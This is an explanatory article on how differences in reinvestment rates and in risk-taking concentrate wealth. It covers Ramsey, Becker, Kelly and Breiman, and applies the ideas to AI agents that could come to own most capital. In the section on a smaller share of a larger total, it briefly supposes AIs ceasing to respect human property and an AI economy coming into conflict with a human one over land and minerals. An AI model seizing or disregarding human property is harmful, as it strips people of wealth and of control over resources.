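# Selection for reinvestment: whether the firms, states and AI agents that reinvest most come to own the economy

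## How differences in reinvestment become differences in wealth

Selection for reinvestment is the process by which owners who reinvest the largest part of their income in capital come to hold a growing part of all wealth. Capital here means everything productive other than human labour: machines, buildings, computer chips, and the company shares that confer ownership of them. An owner can be a family, a pension fund, a state or, where law or practice allows it, software. Economists have studied versions of this process since the 1920s, mostly for households and investors. Interest revived in the 2020s because advanced AI could raise capital's share of income and do some of the reinvesting itself.

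In its plainest form the argument has four premises:

1. Owners differ in their *reinvestment rate*, the fraction of an owner's income from capital that the owner adds to capital instead of consuming it or paying it out.
2. The difference persists through changes of generation, management or software.
3. The return on capital does not fall as capital accumulates.
4. Everyone respects property. No tax, theft, war or revolution takes away what the heavier reinvestors have built up.

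The conclusion is that the *wealth share* of the highest reinvestors, meaning their wealth divided by all wealth, tends to one.

This argument assumes that all owners earn the same return and that income from work is too small to matter. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes the first assumption explicit. If everyone in a fully automated economy faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved at the same rate and earned the same interest, inequality would settle at some high level. If saving rates differ, inequality keeps widening, and it widens faster if the rich also earn higher returns.

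### The wealth-share equation

Take an owner *i* with wealth $W_i$, who earns a return $r$ on it each year and reinvests a fraction $s_i$ of the proceeds. Wealth then grows at the rate $s_i r$:

$$\frac{dW_i}{dt} = s_i\, r\, W_i, \qquad W_i(t) = W_i(0)\, e^{s_i r t}$$

Divide one group's wealth by another's, and everything they have in common drops out:

$$\frac{W_A(t)}{W_H(t)} = \frac{W_A(0)}{W_H(0)}\, e^{(s_A - s_H)\, r\, t}$$

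The *growth gap* in the exponent, $(s_A - s_H)r$, is the difference between the growth rates of the two groups' wealth. If $x$ is the first group's share of total wealth, then $x$ changes each year by the growth gap times $x(1-x)$. The share therefore follows an S-curve, changing slowly while it is tiny, fastest when it is half, and slowly again as it approaches the whole. With many owners, an owner's share rises only while that owner's wealth grows faster than the wealth-weighted average, so a thrifty owner can still lose share when thriftier owners already hold most of the wealth.

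A high return on capital increases its owners' wealth only if they reinvest some of it. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty concluded that capital owners' income must come to dominate because the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy. Ray (2015), in *Nit-Piketty*, objected that this compares a level with a growth rate. A subsistence farmer may earn an excellent return on a small plot but eat all of it ($s = 0$ in the equation above), so the farmer's capital income does not grow. Owners' wealth grows at the rate of return only if they save everything, and that growth is then due to their saving.

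Differences in saving explain some of actual inequality but far from all of it, Ray concludes in *Differential Savings Rates*, a set of lecture slides. He used a discrete version of the equation to calculate what return the rich must have earned if saving alone explained their rising share of income. The top 0.1 percent of Americans went from 2.2 percent of national income to 8 percent. They would have needed a return of 14.4 percent a year if they saved half their income, or 9.6 percent if they saved three quarters. The top 1 percent in Britain, whose share rose from 6 to 15 percent, would have needed 11.4 percent, well above what British stocks returned over the twentieth century. This is a good reason not to explain past inequality with this equation alone, but it matters less for an imagined economy in which pay for skilled work, a large part of the rise in American inequality, no longer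 counts.

### A running example

Suppose AI agents own 1 percent of all wealth and reinvest 95 percent of their capital income, while humans own the other 99 percent and reinvest 50 percent of theirs. Both earn a return of 20 percent a year. AI wealth then grows at 19 percent and human wealth at 10 percent, a gap of 9 percentage points. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth has to rise 99-fold for the two to become equal, which takes $\ln 99 / 0.09$, or about 51 years. At a return of 100 percent, the gap is 45 points and the two become equal after about 10 years.

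| AI agents' wealth share | Years at a 20% return | Years at a 100% return | Human wealth, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 5 | 14 |
| 50% | 51 | 10 | 165 |
| 90% | 75 | 15 | 1,900 |
| 99% | 102 | 20 | 27,000 |

Neither return is a forecast. For scale, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that under transformative AI, economic growth could approach the historical pace of computing hardware, 20 to 30 percent a year. The dates also assume continuous compounding. If owners reinvest only once a year, parity comes later, after about 58 years in the slower case and between 17 and 18 in the faster one.

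The last column is the same for both returns because a higher return raises both groups' growth rates by the same proportion. Each stage arrives sooner, but humans are just as rich when it does. Their wealth at each stage is determined by the two groups' reinvestment rates.

### Why returns have to hold up

On the standard reading, which a large body of estimates supports, premise 3 has been false for most of economic history because labour has been the bottleneck. In Trammell's example, a third hammer adds little for a person with two hands, but hands become more valuable as hammers become plentiful. An owner who accumulates capital faster therefore lowers the return that every owner earns and raises wages, which go to workers whether or not they own anything.

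The running example shows how much a falling return can slow this process. In a textbook economy where a fixed third of output goes to capital, the workforce and technology stay constant, nothing wears out, and workers spend all their wages, the return starts at 20 percent and falls as capital accumulates. Parity now takes roughly 550 years, by which time the return is about 0.4 percent. The AI agents' share still slowly approaches one, because the growth gap shrinks but never closes.

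Wages affect the level at which the AI share of wealth settles, as well as how fast it gets there. In this economy wages total twice all capital income, so if people save a tenth of them, human wealth has a large inflow that doesn't depend on past wealth. The AI share then levels off at about 56 percent. If people save more than 22.5 percent of their wages, it falls towards zero, even though the AI agents reinvest nearly everything. This last case is an old result. Michl, in *Pasinetti Paradox*, recounts how Paul Samuelson and Franco Modigliani showed in 1966 that when workers save enough for their wealth to outgrow the capitalists', the capitalists' share becomes vanishingly small.

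What would remove the brake is *full automation*: a state in which capital, including AI and robots, can produce everything valued without human labour as a bottleneck. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) gives the limit in symbols. Let $K$ be capital, $L$ labour, $\Phi$ the fraction of tasks that machines can do, $\theta$ a number that is higher the more easily one task substitutes for another, and $A$ a productivity constant. Then output $Y$ approaches a simple multiple of capital as the last tasks fall to machines:

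$$Y = A\left((1-\Phi)^{1-\theta} L^{\theta} + \Phi^{1-\theta} K^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}, \qquad Y \to AK \ \text{ as } \ \Phi \to 1$$

In such an "AK" economy the millionth machine adds as much as the first. The return is $A$ less depreciation, however much capital there is, and the wealth-share equation applies unchanged. Something similar can hold even if automation is not quite complete. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that capital accumulation alone can sustain growth if capital substitutes for labour easily enough, but not if the two are complements. With easy substitution, the return falls at first and then levels off above zero. The paper also makes the large assumption that energy and the hardware around the chips stay plentiful. A scarce mineral could reduce the return on capital as scarce labour does now.

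AI has this effect because it is an unusual kind of capital. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat "artificial labour" as a separate input that does the work of labour but can be accumulated like capital. An investor who builds more of it adds labour as well as equipment. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and artificial labour cover all the investment that further automation needs. Before that point, automation can reduce its own funding by shrinking the wages that supply part of it. Breakaway describes the economy as a whole, however, and could happen with ownership spread evenly across the population. There would then be plenty of reinvestment but no selection between owners.

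### A smaller share of a larger total

In the running example, after 102 years humans own 1 percent of everything. They are also 27,000 times richer than when they started, and since they always consume half their capital income, they consume 27,000 times as much. The premises make human wealth grow more slowly than AI wealth; nothing in them makes it shrink. For that, humans would have to consume more than their capital earns, or lose property outright. (People who consume a fixed sum instead of a fixed fraction reinvest more as they grow richer, and their share behaves differently.)

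People who live mainly on wages are less protected. They have little or no capital to compound, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that wages under full automation could rise or fall, depending among other things on natural resources and the direction of technical change. In the example, "humans" is an average over people who own a great deal and people who own nothing.

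*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a "dual human–TAI economy" that follows the same pattern as the example, where TAI is transformative AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. AIs and humans accumulate capital side by side, the AIs respect human property, and the fraction of capital that AIs own tends to one. Growth accelerates, but the extra growth goes to the AIs. Unlike in the example, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka expect the human economy to fall behind because human thinking becomes a negligible input, and they deliberately leave saving behaviour unspecified. Their paper therefore supports the predicted outcome but doesn't test whether reinvestment rates drive it.

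Their next scenario, in which two economies on one planet may come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, shows why an owner's share of total wealth can matter even when the owner's wealth is growing. When supply is fixed, what an owner can buy depends on what everyone else can bid, so a group with 1 percent of wealth can outbid the rest for roughly 1 percent of the land. Political and military influence is probably more like land than like goods whose supply can grow. If the AIs stop respecting human property, premise 4 fails and the reassuring last column of the table no longer applies.

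### Firms that reinvest and owners who reinvest

A firm can reinvest nearly all its profit while its owners reinvest much less. Suppose a firm has capital of 100 and earns a return of 20 percent. It keeps 19 and pays a dividend of 1. Its human shareholders want to consume 10, so they spend the dividend and sell shares worth 9. At the end of the year the firm is worth 119, and the original shareholders hold shares worth 110. The firm has reinvested 95 percent of its profit, but its original shareholders have reinvested only 50 percent.

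Whoever bought the shares has gained the difference. If all human shareholders sell in this way, the only buyers left in the running example are the AI agents, which hold 1 percent of wealth and cannot afford that many shares. So either share prices fall or firms pay out more. Owners' desire to consume therefore limits how much firms can retain across a whole economy, even if any single firm can ignore it.

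An *AI-run firm* is one whose decisions AI makes, whoever legally owns it. An *autonomous economic agent* is an AI system that earns, holds and spends resources on its own account, in law or in practice. The *human share* is the fraction of all wealth whose use humans control and whose returns they can consume. It could stay close to one even if AI-run firms came to produce nearly everything. Reinvestment can lower it only if something other than a human comes to hold the claims to wealth, or if human owners lose control of what they nominally own.

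Owners mostly seem not to spend what their firms retain. In *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2019) used tax records covering all Norwegian households from 2005 to 2015. When capital gains were left out, households with positive wealth saved about 7 percent of their income, and the rich saved no larger a share than the middle. When capital gains were counted as both income and saving, the rate rose from around zero for households without wealth to 35 percent for the richest 1 percent. The rich owned assets that rose in value and did not sell them, which the economists call "saving by holding". The rate that includes capital gains is the relevant one for the wealth-share equation, but part of it reflects rising prices of existing houses and shares, which shift wealth between owners without adding any physical capital.

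### Where a reinvestment rate comes from

The calculations so far have used fixed reinvestment rates. Economists more often derive these rates from *patience*. A patient owner discounts the future at a low rate, and so gives up more consumption now for later wealth. In Fagereng and colleagues' simplest model, whose predictions their Norwegian data contradict, a household saves the fraction $(r-\rho)/(\gamma r)$ of its income, where $r$ is the return, $\rho$ is the household's discount rate and $\gamma$ is its reluctance to let consumption vary over time. With $\gamma = 1$ and a return of 20 percent, a household that reinvests 95 percent of its income has a discount rate of 1 percent a year, and one that reinvests 50 percent has a discount rate of 10 percent.

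If the return rises to 100 percent, these same two owners reinvest 99 and 90 percent of it. Their growth rates still differ by 9 percentage points, and they still take 51 years to reach parity. The ten-year figure in the running example therefore assumes owners who keep their reinvestment rates fixed whatever capital earns. A trust with a rigid charter or an AI agent with a hard-coded rule might do this, but a household that weighs the present against the future would not.

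Patience also makes the argument depend less on premise 3. If these owners live on capital income alone and the return falls below 10 percent, the less patient one starts to spend its capital, while the more patient one keeps accumulating until the return falls to 1 percent.

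## Why the most patient household ends up owning the capital (1928 to 1980)

The idea that returns fall until only the most patient owner still wants to hold capital goes back to *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), in which the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones, so he left discounting out of his main answer. On the last two pages, however, he supposed that families do discount the future, each at its own constant rate, and worked out what equilibrium such an economy could reach.

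### Ramsey's two classes

Ramsey treated each family as if it lived forever. He also set lower and upper limits on consumption. The lower limit is the least income that keeps a family alive. The upper limit is "bliss", the greatest enjoyment anyone can have, which he assumed a finite income could buy.

A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate keeps raising its consumption until it reaches bliss, the point at which it has no use for more. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate lets its consumption fall, spends its capital and goes into debt. Ramsey assumed that it could borrow until its income after interest was just enough to live on. The economy reaches equilibrium only when every family is at one of these limits, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

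Ramsey's upper class can contain many families. If the interest rate settles at 4 percent, families with discount rates of 2 and 3 percent both reach bliss, and the more patient one gains nothing from its extra patience. The most patient household ends up owning everything only if more consumption always brings some further enjoyment. Both families then keep accumulating at 4 percent, and their saving drives the return down until only the more patient one still wants to hold capital.

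### How patience sets the interest rate

The mechanism rests on a comparison that every household makes. It can consume a pound today, or invest the pound and consume $1+r$ pounds next year, where $r$ is the return. If its discount rate is $\rho$, it values enjoyment next year at $1/(1+\rho)$ of the same enjoyment now. When it has arranged its spending as well as it can, shifting one more pound in either direction brings no gain:

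$$u'(c_t) = \frac{1+r}{1+\rho}\, u'(c_{t+1})$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption in year $t$ and $u'$ is marginal utility, the extra enjoyment from spending one more pound, which falls as consumption rises. If $r$ equals $\rho$, the household keeps its consumption constant. If $r$ is higher, next year's marginal utility has to be lower than this year's, so consumption grows. If $r$ is lower, consumption shrinks. The growth rate is roughly $(r-\rho)/\gamma$, with $\gamma$ defined as before.

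Suppose two households have discount rates of 3 and 5 percent, in an economy where the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. While the return is above 5 percent, both households' consumption grows. Once it drops below 5 percent, the less patient household's consumption starts to shrink while the other's still grows. The return eventually settles at 3 percent, the discount rate of the more patient household. At 4 percent, that household's consumption would still be growing. At 2 percent, both households would be living off their capital, and the growing scarcity of capital would push the return back up. When the return is 3 percent, the 5 percent household doesn't want to keep any capital.

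A household with a discount rate of 3.1 percent would end up in the same place. If the two rates were equal, neither household would gain on the other. Krusell and Ríos-Rull's textbook chapter *Inequality* shows that with identical discount rates, any division of wealth can last forever, and which one lasts depends on the starting point. With any permanent difference in patience, however small, the more patient household ends up owning the capital, although this may take a very long time.

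### Becker's theorem

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of the result Ramsey had sketched, in which households cannot borrow against their future wages, so their wealth cannot fall below zero. In the steady state, where nothing changes from year to year, the most patient household owns all the capital, and the return on capital equals that household's discount rate. Every other household owns nothing and spends its whole wage.

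Suppose the return on capital has already settled at 3 percent. Two neighbours each earn £30,000 a year and inherit £500,000 of capital, which brings in another £15,000 a year. Both have $\gamma = 1$. The first has a discount rate of 3 percent, spends £45,000 every year and keeps the £500,000 intact. The second has a discount rate of 5 percent, starts by spending about £69,300 and cuts spending by 2 percent a year. The second neighbour spends more than the first for over 21 years, runs out of capital after about 42, and then lives on the £30,000 of earnings.

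Wages keep the gap in consumption much smaller than the gap in wealth. In a textbook economy where a third of output goes to capital and the patient and the impatient each earn half of all wages, the patient own all the capital in the steady state but consume only twice as much as the impatient. The impatient also benefit from the patient's saving. With a return of 3 percent, the economy has more capital per worker than if everyone had a discount rate of 5 percent, and wages are about 29 percent higher.

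Becker's theorem describes a steady state but doesn't establish whether an economy reaches it. Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015) review later work on this question in *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*. In 1987, Becker and Ciprian Foias found that the capital stock need not converge when households decide period by period. In 2013, Tapan Mitra and Gerhard Sorger returned to Ramsey's original continuous-time setting and proved that the most patient household ends up with all the capital in every equilibrium. This may still take a long time. For the simpler case where everyone has the same discount rate, Ramsey warned that equilibrium might be centuries away, since nobody can save a great deal in a short time.

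### What borrowing does to the floor

Impatient households keep their wages in Becker's economy only because nobody will lend to them against future wages. Becker and Ramsey therefore predict quite different living standards for the poorer class, even though it owns no capital in either case. Becker and colleagues study the cases in between by letting households borrow against a fixed number of years of future wages. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and is owed all the debt, while every other household owes as much as it is allowed to borrow.

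For the impatient neighbour on £30,000, with interest at 3 percent, their borrowing limit implies the following:

| Years of future wages open to borrowing | Long-run debt | Long-run consumption per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | £30,000 |
| 10 | £256,000 | £22,300 |
| 30 | £588,000 | £12,400 |
| No limit | approaches £1 million | approaches zero |

Total consumption is the same in every row, because it depends only on technology and on the most patient household's discount rate. The patient household consumes the interest that impatient households pay. With no limit on borrowing, it eventually consumes the economy's entire output, including what other people's work produces.

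Krusell and Ríos-Rull remark that it is hard to call this outcome unfair, since those who consume little later chose to consume more earlier. The argument is reasonable for one person over one lifetime, but much less convincing when the "household" is a line of descendants. In that case, the grandparents spent £69,300 a year, and their grandchildren live on £30,000 without having had a say in the choice.

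### When wages vanish

If full automation drives wages to zero, the less patient households no longer have a minimum income. The ban on borrowing protected them by stopping them from borrowing against their future wages, so it does nothing for them once they have no future wages.

Without a wage, the impatient neighbour with £500,000 earning 3 percent spends £25,000 in the first year. Capital and spending then both shrink by 2 percent a year, halving every 35 years. After a century the family spends about £3,400 a year, and its spending keeps falling without ever reaching zero. With no wage, the family also misses the rise in wages that other people's saving brings.

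But this decline requires a return below 5 percent, and full automation may keep the return well above that. In an AK economy, technology fixes the return, and patience affects only how fast each owner's wealth grows. At a return of 20 percent, the less patient household's wealth grows by 15 percent a year and the more patient one's by 17 percent. As in the running example, the less patient household's share of wealth shrinks even though its wealth grows. It becomes poor in absolute terms only if wages disappear and something such as scarce land or minerals still lowers the return towards the most patient household's discount rate.

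Shares also change slowly when discount rates are close, as Krusell and Ríos-Rull note. Starting from equal wealth, with no wages and $\gamma = 1$, the 3 percent household needs about 110 years to own 90 percent of the total and 230 years to own 99 percent. Against a rival with a discount rate of 3.1 percent, it would need about 4,600 years to own 99 percent, and few families, firms or states have kept the same preferences for that long.

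### Death and inheritance mix the types

Ramsey also worked out a case in which patience does not lead to concentration. He supposed that people care nothing for their heirs, start their working lives without capital and spend all their savings before they die. The patient still save more when young, but they leave nothing to the next generation, so as a class they hold a constant amount of capital. The interest rate then equals the discount rate of a "marginal saver", who neither saves nor borrows except to provide for old age. One household can end up with all the capital only if families pass on their patience as well as their wealth.

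Actual families seem to pass on their patience only imperfectly. Krusell and Ríos-Rull consider permanent differences in discount rates a poor assumption for dynasties, since preferences are fairly stable within a life but less so between parents and children. The theorem also predicts that the most patient household ends up with all the capital, but by their figures the richest 1 percent of American households held only about 35 percent of wealth in 2022.

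Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, built a model around this imperfect inheritance. Each person has the same fixed chance $d$ of dying in any period. An heir receives the whole fortune but draws a new discount rate at random. People in the model do not plan for their heirs, so the risk of death makes everyone act less patiently, and a person accumulates only if

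$$1+\rho \le (1+r)(1-d)$$

where $r$ is the return after depreciation. With a return of 6 percent and a 2 percent yearly chance of death, the dividing line is a discount rate of about 3.9 percent. People with a discount rate of 3 percent build up capital and, if they live long enough, retire on the income from it. People with a discount rate of 5 percent run their inheritance down and end up living on wages.

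Andolfatto and Redekop prove that, for given wages and returns, wealth settles into a single stable distribution as long as some heirs fall on each side of the line. This distribution spreads wealth over many people and is the same from any starting point, so no initial advantage lasts. The patient are richer on average, but a spendthrift who has just inherited from a thrifty parent can be richer than a careful saver who started with nothing. The proof assumes a cap on individual fortunes, but they regard the cap as a technicality and credit the finite lifespan with stopping accumulation.

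Andolfatto and Redekop's model shows that mixing can prevent complete concentration, but it isn't strong evidence that mixing explains the wealth distribution we observe. They believe they could reproduce any distribution of wealth by choosing a suitable distribution of patience, which would make the model hard to refute with wealth data alone. Its predictions about how wealth and earnings change with age are sharper. The obvious alternative, that people become less patient as they grow richer, does worse because it would eventually leave everyone equally wealthy, and Andolfatto and Redekop see no tendency for people to accumulate less as their wealth grows.

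The mixing matters less when it happens less often. Consider an economy with the same 3 and 5 percent types, no wages and no maximum fortune, where each heir is equally likely to be either type. The patient end up with about 71 percent of all wealth if owners last 50 years on average, and about 95 percent if owners last 500 years on average. In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, longer lives also make everyone effectively more patient, because a lower risk of death has the same effect as a lower discount rate. An owner that never dies and never changes its discount rate, as a foundation with a fixed charter might be, would avoid the mixing entirely.

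## Growth-rate maximization and the attitudes to risk that competition favours (1956 to 1979)

An owner that never dies and never changes its discount rate can still lose everything on a bad investment. The calculations so far gave all owners the same certain return, so the wealth of whichever owner consumed least grew fastest. When returns are risky, an owner that puts its whole fortune into each new venture will eventually pick one that fails, even if it consumes nothing. How fast its wealth grows therefore depends on how it divides the reinvested money between risks, as well as on how much it reinvests.

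### The gambler with a private wire

The standard rule for dividing wealth among risky bets came out of communications engineering. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, imagined a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers still offer the original odds. If the wire were perfect, the gambler would bet everything every time. Kelly asked how much to bet when the wire is noisy and sometimes names the wrong winner.

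Suppose that bets pay even money, that the wire is right with probability $p$, and that the gambler always stakes the same fraction $f$ of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. After $n$ bets, of which the gambler has won $S$, wealth is

$$W_n = W_0\,(1+f)^{S}\,(1-f)^{\,n-S}$$

The order of wins and losses makes no difference. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums: as $n$ grows, the fraction of bets won settles at $p$. The growth rate per bet therefore settles too:

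$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{W_n}{W_0} \;\to\; g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

A larger stake raises this growth rate at first and later lowers it, because a win and a loss of the same size don't cancel. Together they leave the gambler with $1-f^2$ of the starting wealth. The growth rate peaks where $p/(1+f)$ equals $(1-p)/(1-f)$, which gives

$$f^* = p-(1-p) = 2p-1$$

To maximize the long-run growth rate of wealth, a gambler offered an even-money bet should stake a fraction of that wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. For a bet that wins with probability $p$ and pays $b$ pounds on each pound staked, Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, gives the best fraction as $(bp-(1-p))/b$. Choosing bets to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth is called *growth-optimal* or *Kelly* investing.

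Kelly argued that the logarithm appears only because reinvested winnings multiply, and that it has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. He contrasted his gambler with one whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest the winnings. That gambler's winnings add up instead of multiplying, so the Kelly rule doesn't apply to him, and his best policy is to put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected payoff.

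### A bet won 60 percent of the time

If the wire is right 60 percent of the time, the best stake is 20 percent of wealth. The table shows what happens to £1,000 over 100 rounds at this stake and at four others. Growth rates are logarithmic, as in the wealth-share equation.

| Stake each round | Long-run growth per round | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
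| 10% | 1.5% | £4,500 | £7,200 |
| 20% | 2.0% | £7,500 | £50,500 |
| 40% | −0.2% | £780 | £2.2 million |
| 50% | −3.4% | £33 | £13.8 million |
| 100% | ruin | nothing | £83 billion |

The last two columns move in opposite directions once the stake passes 20 percent. Each extra pound staked raises expected wealth, so staking everything maximizes it. But the £83 billion expected from staking everything comes from the case in which the gambler wins all 100 bets, which has a probability of about 6 in 100 billion trillion. In every other case the gambler ends with nothing. Stakes above about 39 percent eventually destroy the fortune, so even a gambler who stakes 40 percent slowly loses it, although every bet is favourable.

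Overestimating the odds is therefore more dangerous than underestimating them. A gambler who estimates the 60 percent chance at 55 percent stakes 10 percent of his capital and still gets three quarters of the best growth rate, while one who estimates it at 70 percent stakes 40 percent and eventually goes broke. A smaller edge leaves less room for error. For a coin that wins 53 percent of the time, Thorp puts the best stake at 6 percent and says that staking more than about 12 percent leads to eventual ruin.

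By the same arithmetic, an owner who reinvests more can lose to one who reinvests less. Suppose one owner consumes nothing and stakes 40 percent of wealth each round, while a second stakes 20 percent and consumes 1 percent of wealth, a quarter of the expected income from the bet. The first owner's wealth shrinks by 0.2 percent a round while the second's grows by 1.0 percent, so the second ends up with practically all the wealth.

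### Breiman's theorem

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who also staked fixed fractions, and he noted that theorems about strategies that change over time remained to be proved. Leo Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), proved them for repeated independent bets with a finite number of outcomes. A rival in Breiman's setting can use any strategy, including one that reacts to everything that has happened so far. If $W^*_n$ is the Kelly gambler's fortune and $W_n$ the rival's, then

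$$\frac{W^*_n}{W_n} \to \infty \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

unless the rival's strategy becomes so close to Kelly's that its total shortfall in expected log growth stays finite. Breiman also showed that, for a sufficiently distant wealth target, no other strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it. In a contest between two owners who face the same bets and consume the same fraction of wealth, the Kelly owner's wealth share tends to one.

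A rival can still be ahead for a while. Someone who stakes everything on the 60/40 bet each round has a 60 percent chance of leading the Kelly gambler after one round, but only a 0.6 percent chance after ten. *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, which extends Breiman's results to more general bets, shows that the expected ratio of any rival's fortune to the Kelly fortune is at most one after any number of rounds. For the gambler who stakes everything, the expected ratio stays at exactly one, because the size of the possible lead grows just enough to offset its falling probability.

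Owners can also lose out by being too cautious. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* applies a different criterion to the same 60/40 bet, dividing average log growth by its standard deviation, and finds that the best stake is zero. An owner who followed that advice would never lose money, but their share of wealth would shrink towards zero if any other owner's wealth grew at 2 percent a round.

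The theorem describes a limit that can take many bets to approach. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba 2016) reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an expected gain of 14 percent of the amount staked. Of 1,000 Kelly investors who each began with $1,000, 870 finished ahead and 166 multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but the unluckiest finished with $18. When investors staked half as much, the median result fell from about $17,000 to about $8,000, but 954 of them finished ahead. Ziemba defends Kelly investing but takes these figures as a reason to bet less than the full Kelly stake. They also imply that luck can decide which owners lead for hundreds of rounds of selection, particularly when the owners stake fairly similar shares of their wealth.

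Breiman's gamblers also take the odds as given, whereas investors' own trades set prices, which affects who survives.

### Samuelson's objection

Kelly granted that if the game had a fixed end, the right stake would depend on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. Later writers sometimes suggested that a long enough game makes this irrelevant, a view Paul Samuelson disputed for decades. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he accepted that over a long sequence the Kelly investor is "virtually certain" to end up richer, but denied that this makes the Kelly strategy the best, or even close to the best, for any finite number of periods.

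His counter-example works for any investor whose utility is a power of wealth. Take Tom, a character from Samuelson's letters to Ziemba, who values wealth by its square root. Since the rounds are independent, Tom's expected utility after $n$ of them is

$$E\left[\sqrt{W_n}\right] = \sqrt{W_0}\,\left(p\sqrt{1+f} + (1-p)\sqrt{1-f}\right)^n$$

The stake that makes the bracket largest is best for one round, a hundred rounds or a million. For the 60/40 bet, Tom's best stake is 38.5 percent, at which his wealth grows by only 0.1 percent a round in the long run. Harriet is more cautious, and her utility is minus one divided by wealth. She stakes 10.1 percent however many rounds she plays.

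By Tom's own standards, adopting the Kelly stake for 100 rounds would be as bad as giving away 61 percent of his starting wealth, and more rounds would make it worse. Yet a Kelly investor betting on the same coin tosses has about an 82 percent chance of being ahead of Tom after 100 rounds, and about a 99.9 percent chance after 1,000. Tom knowingly accepts that he will probably end up behind in exchange for a small chance of a much larger fortune.

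*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) shows how small that chance becomes. It proves that over long horizons, the choices of an investor like Tom depend on a single frequency of good and bad outcomes that almost never occurs. Such investors choose the portfolio that a Kelly investor would choose if the odds were different. In the 60/40 example, Tom bets as a Kelly investor would on a coin that wins 69 percent of the time, and Harriet as one would on a coin that wins 55 percent of the time. Over 1,000 tosses, the real coin has less than one chance in a hundred million of winning at least 69 percent of the time. Only investors with logarithmic utility plan for the frequencies they will actually see. The paper takes no position on whether it is reasonable to care so much about unlikely frequencies.

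Samuelson's argument is about what investors should do given their own tastes, and on that question he was right. Ziemba, whose paper is a reply to Samuelson, calls his points theoretically correct. But the argument does not contradict Breiman's theorem. Samuelson (1979), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, opened by conceding that whoever maximizes the mean logarithm of wealth will beat him with a probability that approaches one. No investor has a duty to bet like Kelly's gambler, but if some owners do so, out of habit or because a charter requires it, their share of wealth will almost certainly rise at the expense of owners with other tastes. The economist Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, made the same distinction. He thought it fair to say that the Kelly portfolio "does better" in the long run, but denied that someone with a finite life and bills to pay must therefore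 choose it.

### Shared and independent risks

A group of owners can do much better than a single owner, such as Tom or the Kelly investor, if its members make independent bets and share the results. Suppose a large pool of copies of one investor divides its wealth equally. Each copy stakes its whole share on its own 60/40 bet, and the copies then pool the proceeds and divide them again. Almost exactly 60 percent of the copies double their money and the rest lose everything, so the pool's wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, or 18 percent in log terms. If the pool started with 1 percent of all wealth and a Kelly investor betting on one coin held the rest, the pool would own half of the total after about 28 rounds.

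If one coin decides every copy's bet, the pool gains nothing from its size. Its best stake is again 20 percent, which gives a growth rate of 2.0 percent. If the copies stake everything, the first loss ruins them all. This is a *shared risk*, which affects all members of a group at once and so cannot average out within it. Copies of the same investor probably share many risks, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

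The pool also has to keep sharing. If a million gamblers each stake everything on independent 60/40 bets every round and keep their own winnings, their combined wealth at first grows by about 20 percent a round, as the pool's does. After 27 rounds, however, only about one of them has any money left. That gambler has 134 million times the starting stake and will probably lose it all within the next two rounds. The pool avoids this by giving money back to the losers after every round. But a pool of only ten members can still be ruined, because all ten will lose in the same round about once in 9,500 rounds.

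Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, make sharing of this kind into an explanation of why cooperation evolves. Random ups and downs don't affect the growth of expected wealth, but they reduce the growth rate that an individual experiences over a long time. Sharing makes the ups and downs smaller, so those who share outgrow otherwise similar individuals who don't. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion (2019)* treats the case in which wealth fluctuates continuously. If each member's wealth has average growth $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, a pool of $N$ members has volatility $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, and its long-run growth rate is

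$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2N}$$

With average growth of 5 percent and volatility of 20 percent, one member alone grows by 3 percent a year, a pool of two by 4 percent and a pool of ten by 4.8 percent. Shared risk limits this gain. If the members' fluctuations have a correlation of one half, no pool, however large, can grow faster than 4 percent a year.

A weakness of sharing is that each winner in the 60/40 pool hands over 40 percent of what it holds, and would be richer that evening if it left. Peters and Adamou show that members that stay do better over time, but this may not persuade one that has just won. The pool therefore needs enforceable contracts, or members that care more about its total wealth than about their own holdings.

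Competition between groups of this kind favours different attitudes to different risks. Towards independent risks that members share, the fastest-growing group is close to risk-neutral: it takes any bet with a positive expected gain, as long as each bet is small compared with the total. Towards shared risks, it behaves like Kelly's gambler. (The economist Robin Hanson later applied this distinction to copies of emulated brains.)

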